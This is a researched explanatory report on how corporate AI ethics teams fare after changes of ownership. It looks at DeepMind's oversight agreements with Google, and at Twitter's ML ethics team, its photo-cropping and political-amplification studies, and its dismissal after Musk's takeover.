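# The closure of corporate AI ethics teams after changes of ownership, and what it shows about internal safety governance

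## What AI ethics teams do and what counts as a change of owner

An AI ethics team is a group of employees whose job is to study and reduce the social harms of their company's AI systems, such as a hiring tool that ranks women lower or a feed that serves one group of users worse than another. Many companies call it a "responsible AI team". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people working on AI in industry, estimates that most technology companies took up this work in 2018. Several companies have since closed their teams, split them up or put them under new managers. The best-known closure was at Twitter in 2022. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reports that Twitter cut its team less than a week after Elon Musk became chief executive.

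An ethics team gets its pay, its data and its permission to publish from the company it examines. Whoever buys the company gains control of all three. What happens to the team afterwards is therefore some evidence of how far outsiders can rely on a company to check its own AI.

### Ethics teams, safety teams, and trust and safety

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) is based on interviews, conducted from February to July 2023, with 26 people who did ethics work at eight technology companies. Their work included measuring the harms of AI products, advising colleagues on remedies, maintaining the tools for applying those remedies, auditing systems and red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to see how it fails. In the pre-2023 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, individual enthusiasts often did this kind of work. Later studies describe specialised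 jobs and regular procedures, including fairness testing, which compares a system's results across social groups.

A safety team tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and designs safeguards against them. The harms it looks for are larger and mostly have not happened yet. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual technical domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act harmfully on their own. A safety team might check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, then whether the filter that blocks such help withstands attempts to bypass it. OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks of this kind until the company reportedly disbanded it (Dent, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining'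 process*, 2026).

A trust and safety department writes and enforces an online platform's rules on content and conduct, and its main concern is what users do. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), in *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams*, traces Google's department largely to efforts to stop people from gaming its search rankings, and the departments at marketplaces such as Amazon to fraudulent listings. TSPA also counts the staff who answer police requests and the engineers who automate the rules as part of trust and safety. The CrimRxiv Consortium, citing the association, reports that more than 100,000 people work in the field worldwide.

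A team's duties are a safer guide than its name, because the work of different teams overlaps and their labels are unreliable. Some of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed worked under the label "trust and safety", though many people in that field do not work on AI ethics. In *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), DIGITIMES calls the same group of about 90 people a "safety team" in the headline and a "responsibility team" in the summary.

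Where the team sits in the company matters as much. A central policy office writes company-wide rules, advises on the law and reviews hard cases. Specialists inside product teams apply those rules to what their colleagues are building. Microsoft has both, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. Its Office of Responsible AI guides product teams on "sensitive uses", meaning systems that could affect a person's legal status or life chances, cause serious injury or restrict human rights. Employees it calls "champions" sit in the product groups and help with day-to-day compliance. Microsoft reports that it handled more than 450 sensitive-use cases in the year to June 2026, a figure that counts reviews rather than products changed.

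Until 2023 Microsoft also had a central team of ethicists who researched possible harms and advised product teams. Bove reports that the policy office remained after the team closed. A company can close its ethics team and still truthfully say it has an office for responsible AI.

Neither position is clearly better. Specialists inside a product team know what is coming and when, but they work for people whose goal is to ship it. A central team has more distance from that goal but knows less about what is being built. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had belonged to a fully staffed team with engineers and designers but no product of its own, that had to go round the company looking for products to work on.

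### From a suspicion to a product decision

Suppose a model that ranks posts in a feed seems to serve speakers of some languages worse than others. The ethics team may learn of the possible problem from a press report, a pre-election check or an informal conversation with an engineer. The interviews in *Minimum Viable Ethics* suggest that teams often learn of problems through such conversations, because at many companies nobody is required to tell the ethics team what is in development.

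The team then needs access to the product. One interviewee could not get a connection to the version users would see and had to write scripts to scrape data from it. Companies also often do not know their users' race or other characteristics, so ethics staff use language, region or postcode as stand-ins. These can divide a global platform's users into hundreds of groups. One team summarised a model's performance across groups by its variance, which is low when the model serves all groups about equally well, and by the outliers, the groups it serves unusually well or badly.

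After measuring the gap, the team reports it to the people responsible for the product and proposes remedies. At companies with settled procedures, the product team must itself submit risk assessments and fairness figures before a launch, and reviewers at several checkpoints decide which changes it must make immediately and which can wait for a later version. At other companies, the report starts a negotiation with the product team.

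The product team makes the final call. In one case from the interviews, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests. The product team considered answering them a selling point and kept the feature, but accepted stricter limits in other parts of the system in exchange. The interviewee who described this case also recalled the instructions given three months before a major launch: "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company had ethics guidelines in writing and a formal release procedure.

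Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that ethics staff have much more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. This evidence comes only from interviews with ethics staff, and a product manager might describe the same negotiations differently. But the finding isn't just a complaint, because several interviewees thought this division of control was right and saw their role as supplying information.

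### Changes of owner and other events

A change of owner is a transaction that gives control of a company to different people or a different entity. It can be an acquisition, in which a buyer takes control of a company, or a merger, in which two companies become one. Owners elect the board of directors, the board appoints the chief executive, and the chief executive decides, or picks the people who decide, what an ethics team can spend, who leads it, what it may publish and whether its objections can delay a release. A new owner can therefore replace the board and, through it, change any of these people and decisions, within the limits of contracts and law. Other corporate events get similar news coverage but shift less control.

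| Event | Budget | Appointments | Publication and release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition or merger | The new owner sets it, directly or through a new board | The new owner can replace the board, the chief executive and any manager below | The new owner can rewrite the rules for both |
| Restructuring (a change in legal form or in owners' rights) | Usually stays with the same managers | May change who elects the board | Stays put, unless the new charter gives a say to a board committee or another body |
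| Stock market listing | Stays with management, under pressure from new shareholders | New shareholders gain votes, though founders with extra votes may keep control | Release decisions stay put; securities law adds duties of disclosure |
| New chief executive | The new chief executive divides it up, within limits that the board sets | The new chief executive chooses the senior managers | The new chief executive can change both policies; the board can overrule |
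| Ordinary layoff | Management uses a power it already had | No change in who appoints | No change in who decides, though fewer people remain to object |

These events often happen together. For example, a buyer may appoint a new chief executive who orders a layoff, so that three rows of the table apply within a week. The sale still counts as a change of owner because it gave the buyer the power to make the other changes.

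Some transactions fall just outside the definition. In June 2026 Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up that sells security tools for AI systems, without buying the company. Four months later Meta was reportedly letting them go. A Meta spokesperson blamed clashing work styles, according to Asianet Newsable in *META Parts Ways With Virtue AI Hires*. For them, the effect was much like that of an acquisition followed by job cuts.

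### What a team can lose

Three properties of a team are better signs than headcount of whether its work still functions. Headcount is the easiest to report, but it can be misleading.

A team is independent to the extent that the people it examines cannot punish it or stop it from reaching and reporting findings. The clearest sign is who can dismiss the team's head. Other signs are whether the team can get data without the product team's permission and whether its reports reach the board without passing through the managers they concern. Companies already have internal audit units built along these lines, which test whether the company's own controls work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that the developers of the most advanced AI should have such a unit, answerable to the board and organisationally separate from senior management. He also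 warns that senior management can capture the unit, so formal separation does not guarantee independence.

Influence is how far a team's findings change what the company builds, releases or withdraws. Evidence of influence includes a release that the company delayed, altered or cancelled because of a finding, a requirement that the team approve products before launch, and a fairness target among product managers' own goals.

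Continuity is how far the people, data, tools, duties and commitments of the work survive a change in the company. An observer can ask whether the old datasets and tests are still in use, whether a named person now has each of the team's former duties, and whether the company still keeps the promises it published. People matter because much of what they know is unwritten. Some of the ethics staff whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed came across models that nobody at the company fully understood, because the original developers had left. Tools last longer when engineers build them into shared systems. One team had added a fairness measure to the platform its company uses to test product changes. Such a measure can keep running after its makers have left, but whether anyone acts on it depends on influence.

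A company can eliminate, disperse or relocate an ethics team. In elimination, it dismisses the staff, as Amazon did with the ethical AI unit at its streaming service Twitch. In dispersal, it splits them among other teams. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of around two dozen engineers and researchers in 2022, and says that most of them went to work with product teams. Bove describes both the Twitch and Meta cases. In relocation, the staff move together under a different manager. Google, for example, decided to shift its 90-person group from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to the department that handles lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES reports concern inside the company that the group would lose independence. Journalists tend to write "disbanded" for both elimination and dispersal, although the company keeps much more of the team's expertise after dispersal.

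In a hypothetical case, a photo-sharing company has a twelve-person ethics team whose head reports to the head of product. In the year before the company is sold, the team delivers ten reports. Four of them lead to product changes, and one of those four delays a launch by a month. A larger company then buys the whole firm.

Suppose the buyer keeps all twelve people, on the same pay and under the same team name, but moves launch decisions to a committee at its own headquarters. The team has no seat on the committee, which reads the team's reports after the launch. The team delivers another ten reports, and none of them changes a product. The team has lost its influence, although its people, data and tools remain and a headcount would show no loss.

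Suppose instead that the buyer abolishes the team. Three people leave, and the other nine move together to the buyer's compliance department. They keep their data and tools, and have a written duty to test every model before release. Their new manager answers to the board and can stop a launch. A newspaper could accurately report that the company had closed its ethics team, yet the duties continue and the staff have more power than before. They are also more independent, because before the sale they worked for the person whose products they examined. Any judgement of a real takeover should compare the team's position before and after the sale, since the team may not have been independent to begin with.

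### Did the change of owner cause the cut?

For each case, the question is whether the change of owner caused the cut or the cut would have happened anyway. The proper comparison is with the same company in the same months under its old owner, which nobody can observe.

An ethics team that closes after a change of owner may have closed for other reasons. Technology companies laid off more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, according to Bove. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all closed ethics teams around the time of the Twitter dismissal, though none of the three had changed owners. Ethics teams cost money and bring in little measurable income, so they are easy to cut in a downturn whoever owns the company. Financial trouble can also lead to both a sale and a closure, since a struggling company is more likely to seek a buyer and more likely to cut staff.

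The most direct evidence of whether a sale caused a cut would be a plan from before the sale that shows what the old management meant to do. If a buyer dismisses half the company and half the ethics team, the sale may explain the layoff even if the buyer has no view about ethics, whereas a buyer that dismisses half the company and the whole ethics team has probably made a choice about that work in particular. Similar companies that kept their owners give a rough idea of what might have happened without a sale. A cut within days of a sale suggests that the buyer did not stop to assess the work, but speed is weaker evidence than it looks, because the old management might have made the same cut a month later.

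A sale may also be only part of the reason a team closes. It can bring forward a cut that was already coming, or lead the company to dismiss staff it had planned to move to other teams. This makes a considerable difference to continuity, because staff with three months' notice can write down how their tests work and hand over the data, which they can't do if they lose their accounts overnight.

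## DeepMind's agreements with Google, 2014 to 2021

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010, tried to secure oversight of its technology before they sold the company to Google in January 2014. Google paid $600 million according to *DeepMind and Google*, a long article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, and $650 million according to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about the company. The case concerns review boards and contracts more than an ethics team, but it bears on what a seller can obtain from a buyer. The founders' bargaining position was about as strong as a seller's ever is, because Google badly wanted their agreement when they asked for oversight.

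### The sale and the ethics board

According to Mallaby, Hassabis and Suleyman insisted that Google not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and that an ethics and safety board review how Google used the technology. The founders would sit on the board with several prominent outsiders, which would dilute Google's control. Hassabis also wanted to stay in London and keep his own way of hiring.

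Don Harrison, who handled acquisitions at Google, disliked the idea because Google would be paying a great deal for a company and accepting less control over it. As a lawyer, he also doubted that a company could sign a contract that kept it from pursuing its shareholders' best interests, and he feared they would sue. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, shared these worries at first but later sided with Hassabis. Harrison told Mallaby that Google would never have agreed if it had not been convinced that Hassabis was the future of its AI strategy.

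According to 9to5Google's summary of the *1843* article, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Under it, Google could not take control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. The ethics board would have sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, that DeepMind created. This description of the contract comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal. AGI did not exist, and the board's power over it gave the board no say over the ordinary products that Google might build with DeepMind's research in the meantime.

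Criticism of the board's secrecy began within two weeks of the sale, when the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on a board. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies who sat on the board, what it discussed and whether it had met. The only answer it got on the record came at a press conference in January 2016, when Hassabis said that the board had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and its discussions were confidential.

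Mallaby's book describes at least one meeting of DeepMind's safety board, and *Book review: The Infinity Machine* quotes the account. At the meeting, held at Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans. Both then backed OpenAI, a rival laboratory, and Hassabis was angry that they had used what they heard. The episode shows a practical difficulty with outside overseers in a small field, because the people who know enough to judge the work may also want to compete with it. The episode does not explain why the companies kept even the members' names secret.

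### The health unit's review panel

DeepMind's second experiment was far more open. In February 2016 the company set up DeepMind Health to work with hospitals of the National Health Service (NHS), Britain's publicly funded health system. Its main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. Streams used a standard NHS formula and no machine learning. The unit launched with a panel of nine unpaid outsiders, including Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who became its chair; Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*; and Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist.

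The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) sets out the panel's terms. Members signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press whenever they wished. They had a yearly budget of £50,000, which they overspent by £9,315 with DeepMind's consent, and they hired lawyers and security testers without needing its approval. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year. Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example. But Suleyman had picked every member, and DeepMind provided all the panel's money.

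The panel's first major subject was the transfer of 1.6 million patients' identifiable records to DeepMind. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had provided them in late 2015 so that DeepMind could test Streams. The panel's lawyer concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. That same week, the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law. The panel's security testers found eleven weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten of them minor.

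Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that the independent review panel had received full access to the unit's work. But Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reports that the reviewers seemed unsure at their own press briefing how the company applied AI to medical records.

The panel still had some influence. In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that the company had published its new hospital contracts, dealt with the security weaknesses and greatly expanded its work with patients, as the panel had urged. DeepMind Health's managers could make all of these changes without asking Google.

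In its second report, the panel also asked what would happen to DeepMind Health's promises that went beyond the law if Alphabet, the parent company of both Google and DeepMind, gave a contrary order, or if a new chief executive took over. One promise on DeepMind's website was that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services". The panel noted that a breast-screening project was already going to use Google's cloud storage. It saw good security reasons for this, but asked the company to explain in plain words what "connected" meant. It also recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make its public commitments hold through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

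Five months later, in November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free deal, accused DeepMind of breaking its promise to keep patients' records apart from Google. DeepMind answered that the hospitals still controlled the data, and that the contracts and data protection law still governed its use. The move did not by itself change legal control of the records, but Powles's complaint was about who would run the service, and she was right about that. Google staff would now maintain the app for patients who had heard that DeepMind Health was separate from Google.

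Google had talked in 2018 of restructuring the panel, but closed it with the move instead. DeepMind said that a body set up for a British unit was unlikely to suit a product intended for global use. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reports that members had questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Global reach would have justified adding members from other countries, but it is a weak reason for having no panel, particularly when the members had warned about this change of management.

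### The attempt to leave Google

While the health panel was at work, DeepMind's leaders were also trying to change who controlled the whole company. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), drawing on Mallaby's book, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards separating DeepMind from Google. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind leave.

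The proposals varied in how much Google would give up. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that mentions a partial spin-out, which would make DeepMind a company partly separate from Google, and a legal structure of the kind that non-profit groups use. The argument for the non-profit form was that no single company should control AI as powerful as DeepMind hoped to build, according to a passage from The Verge quoted in the forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in.

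Google's argument about money had merit. Mallaby puts DeepMind's yearly staff costs soon after the sale at $260 million, about six times the company's total spending in its first three years. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have covered less than four years of staff costs, with nothing left for computers. An independent DeepMind would soon have needed another rich backer, who might also have asked for control.

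Google ended the talks in April 2021, a few months after the two leaders of its own ethical AI team had lost their jobs. According to Singh, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on. This was nearly the opposite of what the founders had asked for in 2014, when they wanted outsiders on the board to dilute Google's control. The founders also spent years seeking a new legal structure, which suggests that they had little faith in the first agreement, since a board with secure control over any AGI would have given them much of what they wanted from a separation.

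### Who could enforce the promises

| Arrangement | Was it public? | Who could enforce it? | What happened when Google wanted closer control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Safety Review Agreement | No; details come from interviews and unnamed sources | DeepMind, and perhaps its founders | Unknown; by 2021 the plan was for a board mostly of Google executives |
| Independent Review Panel | Yes, including its budget and reports | Nobody; members could only publish their objections | Google closed it |
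| Contracts with NHS hospitals | Yes, with some passages blacked out | The hospitals | The limits on the use of data stayed in force, by DeepMind's account |
| Separate legal structure | No | Nobody, since Google never signed it | Google ended the talks |

A buyer's promise to the company it is acquiring becomes hard to enforce after the sale, which is easy to miss during negotiations. Before the sale, DeepMind and Google were separate companies, and either could have taken the other to court. Afterwards, Google owned DeepMind and could replace the directors who would decide whether DeepMind sued. If the founders had signed in their own names, they might have kept a right to sue, but they would have been suing their employer.

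People outside the deal had even less power to enforce it. Under English law, an outsider can usually enforce a contract term only if the contract allows it or the term is meant to benefit that person. Nothing in the published accounts of the 2014 agreement suggests that it gave this right to a regulator, a charity or the public. The text was also secret, so outsiders could not have shown that Google had broken it.

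Unlike DeepMind's founders, the hospitals were independent of Google. Each hospital trust had its own managers, lawyers and legal duties, and Google could not replace any of them. The review panel's lawyer noted that combining patient records with Google's other data would have breached the Royal Free's contract. Moorfields, an eye hospital that supplied DeepMind with scans for research, kept control of the cleaned-up data and could stop DeepMind from using it without having to win a lawsuit. But these rights covered only patient data at particular hospitals, and no hospital could use them to keep the review panel running or to decide what DeepMind built next.

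The founders could have copied this arrangement in 2014 by giving an outside foundation, with its own money and lawyers, the right to enforce the ethics agreement. The foundation would have needed access to the contract, a right to information about DeepMind's work, and members whom Google could not dismiss. Harrison's fear of shareholder lawsuits suggests that Google would have resisted, though this would have been a smaller concession than the separation the founders sought later.

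In practice, the founders' leverage came from Google's need for Hassabis. Harrison told Mallaby that Google could accept losing the founder or chief executive in up to half of its acquisitions, but that in this one it wanted Hassabis as well as the company. As long as that was true, Hassabis could threaten to resign, and Google had reason to listen whatever the contract's terms. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge of both. The merger increased his influence within Google and made DeepMind harder to separate from the company.

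This kind of protection depends on one person staying in one job. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hassabis left the post in August 2026, the same year that Google decided to move DeepMind's responsibility team into its policy department. Several engineers told Fortune that they feared for the barrier between DeepMind and its parent (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

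The ban on military use has had the hardest test. In July 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, discussed the resignation of Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who says he tried to stop Google from opening its models to the US Department of War for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz thinks this is exactly the kind of deal Hassabis meant to prevent when he made the ban a condition of selling DeepMind. He may be right, but the 2014 condition covered DeepMind's technology, and since the two laboratories merged it has been hard to say which of Google's models that includes. Because the contract is still private, outsiders cannot tell whether Google broke the condition, renegotiated it or had let it lapse years before.

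## Twitter's ethics team, its research and its dismissal, 2020 to 2022

The members of Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to Facebook's owner) were ordinary employees, and their standing depended on managers who valued the work. They had no agreements like those that DeepMind's founders negotiated with Google. In 2021 the team and its colleagues published evidence that Twitter's algorithms favoured some groups of people over others. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk took control, the company dismissed all but one of the team's members.

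### A team inside engineering

In 2019 Twitter announced a research partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, to make machine learning (ML) fairer and more accountable. In April 2021 it launched a company-wide programme called Responsible ML and put its META team in charge. According to Twitter's *Introducing responsible machine learning initiative*, the team consisted of engineers, researchers and data scientists who would look for unintended harms in the company's algorithms and help decide which to tackle first. A wider working group included people from product teams and from trust and safety.

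Rumman Chowdhury became META's director in February 2021. She had led responsible AI work at the consultancy Accenture and then founded Parity AI, a start-up that helped companies audit their models. Twitter hired her and her staff within months. In Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021), an interview from her first half-year, she said the team regularly met some of the most senior people in the company. She also said she would be disappointed in a job that only produced papers, because academics could do that. People inside a company, she said, had a duty to change its products.

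Chowdhury's plan began with a catalogue of Twitter's models. The engineers responsible for each model would answer questions to classify it as high, medium or low risk, and would then test it with META. The team also planned to train engineers, while another group built tools for them to check their own models. She wanted META's members to advise product teams as "trusted consultants", and nothing in Twitter's public descriptions suggests that they could stop a launch.

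Twitter did not state the team's size in its announcement. Chowdhury was hiring "pretty aggressively" in mid-2021, and posts members wrote when they lost their jobs suggest the team had at least seven people.

The team had a good reputation outside the company. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team until Google fired her that February, praised the programme's approach, according to The Next Web. Twitter also cited the programme in Washington, where Lauren Culbertson, testifying for the company before the US Senate Judiciary Committee, listed Responsible ML among four projects meant to earn the public's trust.

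In April 2021 Twitter promised analyses of bias in how it cropped photos, how its feed treated different racial groups, and how it treated different political views in seven countries. It had published two of the three by the end of October.

### The photo-cropping study

From 2018, Twitter used a model to choose which part of a photo to show in the feed. Its developers had trained the model on records of where people's eyes rest in pictures. The model gave each point in a photo a "saliency" score, predicting how likely people were to look there, and the software cropped the photo around the highest-scoring point.

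In September 2020 users posted examples in which Twitter's automatic image cropping showed a white face rather than a Black one, or a woman's body rather than her head. Twitter replied on 1 October in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that its own tests had found no racial or gender bias. It admitted that it should have published those tests, and promised to rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control.

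The original test had put two faces side by side 200 times for each pair of groups and counted which face the algorithm chose. Two hundred trials are too few to rule out a modest bias, because chance alone can move the result by about seven percentage points either way.

In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Kyra Yee and Uthaipon Tantipongpipat, of Twitter's META team, and Shubhanshu Mishra, of another research team at the company, ran a similar test on a much larger scale. They took photos of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that also records gender and ethnic group, and sorted them into 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. For each of the six possible pairings of these groups, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pairing,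 which cut the margin of error to about one percentage point.

A model with no preference would choose each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gave the main results as differences from that even split, which correspond to these rates:

| Comparison | Group the model favoured | How often it chose that group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
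| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

The gap was widest between white women and Black men, where the model chose the woman 63.5% of the time. The overall racial gap was four points, small enough that the original 200 trials could easily have missed it.

The model favored white men over Black men when their photos were joined into one picture, but this reversed when the researchers scored each photo separately and compared the top scores. The model's scores apparently depended on the whole joined picture, including the background. Most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. Yee and colleagues offered this as a tentative explanation and said it would not excuse the disparity.

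Twitter's team found less support for the complaint that the automatic crop focused on women's bodies instead of their faces. The team tested 100 photos of each gender, chosen because the crop had a good chance of missing the head, and at most three per gender were cropped that way. Those crops usually centred on a detail such as the number on a sports shirt. The results give no sign of a common fault, though a sample of this size could miss a rare one.

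The researchers' broader objection would have applied even to a model that treated every group equally. The software always cropped around the highest score, so if two faces in a photo scored almost the same, it chose the slightly higher one every time, and everyone who posted that photo got the same crop. Yee and colleagues called this "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for the input that gives the largest value. They also objected that users had no say in how the software presented them, and recommended that Twitter remove this kind of cropping.

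Gizmodo (2022) credited the team with getting Twitter to stop using the algorithm, but the timing makes this doubtful. Twitter promised to cut back automatic cropping in October 2020, before Chowdhury arrived and while the new analysis was under way. It began testing uncropped photos in its phone apps in March 2021 and had released them to everyone by the time it published the study on 19 May. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that the company's response to the complaints "pre-dated" her.

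The team's evidence affected the outcome. In 2020 Twitter promised to rely less on the model, but by May 2021 it had concluded that people were better placed than an algorithm to decide how to crop a photo. However, complaints from users had started the change, and Twitter sacrificed little by making it, since photo previews are a minor feature and the feed only became somewhat less tidy.

### A contest to find more bias

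Twitter published the code for the cropping study, which made the team's next project possible. Chowdhury wanted to pay outsiders to report bias, as software companies have long done for security flaws. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter’s decision to open up its image cropping* (2021), she got the idea at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, three years earlier. Parag Agrawal, then Twitter's chief technology officer, approved it. META had about seven weeks to prepare after the first e-mail about the 2021 conference.

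The contest opened on 30 July 2021 and entries closed a week later. The prizes totalled $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Entrants received the cropping model and looked for harms the team had missed. The winner showed that the model preferred faces that were slim, young, smooth-skinned, light or warm in colour, and stereotypically feminine. Other entries showed that it tended to crop out people with white or grey hair and favoured English over Arabic script. Wagner, in *Hackathon Points to More Biases in Twitter Algorithm*, reports that entrants also found bias against disabled people and Muslims.

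These results exposed a gap in the team's own study, which had compared two races and two genders. The study did not test for bias by age, disability or script, so a larger sample of the same kind would not have revealed it.

The contest is weak evidence of influence, though. Twitter had already released uncropped photos in its phone apps, so entrants were examining a model the company was giving up. Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*, a late-2021 article based on an interview with Chowdhury and her product lead, Jutta Williams, says that Twitter later announced an end to cropping in previews. This completed a change that had begun before the contest. Entrants could not examine the feed-ranking algorithms, which mattered far more to Twitter's business.

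### How the feed treated politicians

Until 2016, Twitter's home feed showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. The company then began to rank posts by how likely each user was to like, share or reply to them, and to add some posts from accounts the user did not follow. It kept a randomly chosen 1% of users on the old feed to measure the effect of the ranking. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used this group to study how ranking affected the reach of political posts.

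The researchers compared the 1% with a random 4% who had the ranked feed. The groups contained about 11.6 million and 46.5 million users, according to The Conversation's *Twitter’s algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. Between 1 April and 15 August 2020, the researchers followed posts from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They counted a post as seen if at least half of it stayed on a user's screen for half a second.

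The measure of amplification compares how far the same posts reached in the two groups:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the posts ÷ share of old-feed users who saw them − 1) × 100%

If 3% of the ranked group and 2% of the old-feed group see a party's posts, the amplification is 50%. Amplification of zero means ranking made no difference.

Ranking increased the reach of every major party in the study. In six of the seven countries, it amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where reach rose by 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the United Kingdom, it rose by 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the seventh country, the difference was not statistically significant. Parties on the far left and far right generally got less amplification than moderate ones in the same country,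 contrary to the common belief that such feeds favor the extremes.

When the researchers examined each account separately, politicians on the right did no better than those on the left. The party figures can still differ because they count each reader once. Suppose ranking gives two politicians from the same party 100 extra readers each. The party gains 100 readers if these are the same people, and 200 if they are all different. Right-wing parties could therefore reach more people in total even if their individual members had no advantage.

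The results for American news were weaker. The researchers examined about 100 million posts that linked to articles from outlets with a political rating. Under one organisation's ratings, the feed amplified partisan right-wing outlets slightly more than left-wing ones, and centrist outlets the least. Under another organisation's ratings, it amplified left-wing outlets clearly less than the others, and most of the others about equally.

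Ranking affected both groups in the experiment, because people on the old feed still saw posts that others had found through the ranked feed and shared. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the measured effect smaller than the true one. Twitter had also changed the ranked feed over the years, using differences between the groups to improve it.

This study was at most partly META's work. Twitter had set up the experiment in 2016, and the data came from 2020, before Chowdhury joined. The paper has six authors (Ferenc Huszár, Sofia Ira Ktena, Conor O'Brien, Luca Belli, Andrew Schlaikjer and Moritz Hardt) and does not list their teams. Hardt was a paid consultant. Belli has the clearest link to META, since Research Live (2021) names him and Chowdhury as the writers of Twitter's post about the results. In a message quoted in Engadget's *Twitter says its algorithms amplify the ‘political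 right’*, Chowdhury praised the researchers for showing what was happening and said that META would examine why.

The right response from Twitter depended on why its ranking models amplified right-wing politicians. The models might have had a fault that engineers could correct, or right-wing politicians might have written posts that drew more replies, which the models treated as a sign of interest. In *Twitter Amplifies Conservative Politicians. Is it Because Users Mock Them?* (The Washington Post, 2021), researchers at New York University proposed that many of those replies were hostile. If they were right, left-wing users who mocked a conservative politician were helping to spread the politician's posts. It is not obvious that Twitter should have corrected for that, and Chowdhury told Platformer that nobody wanted the company to engage in "social engineering of people's voices".

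Twitter said it needed to find the cause before deciding what changes, if any, to make, so the study led to no announced change in the ranking. The study is better evidence of the team's independence, because the company published a result that annoyed people on both sides of politics and that no law required it to disclose. That independence still depended on management's consent. Platformer observed that an executive or director could easily have argued against such work, and warned that teams like META were fragile and that META's long-term future was not assured.

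### The months before the takeover

Musk signed an agreement to buy Twitter in April 2022, and the sale closed in late October. Agrawal, who had approved the bias contest, was by then chief executive. In May he froze hiring and dismissed two senior executives, one of them on paternity leave (Taylor, 2022, *‘This isn’t how I imagined leaving’*). Twitter was therefore already short of money, confidence or both under its old owners.

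Another research group at Twitter also had a turbulent year, according to an account reproduced by MediaWell. It lost its boss, the vice president of design, on the last day of a staff outing, and the turmoil peaked when Musk signed the deal.

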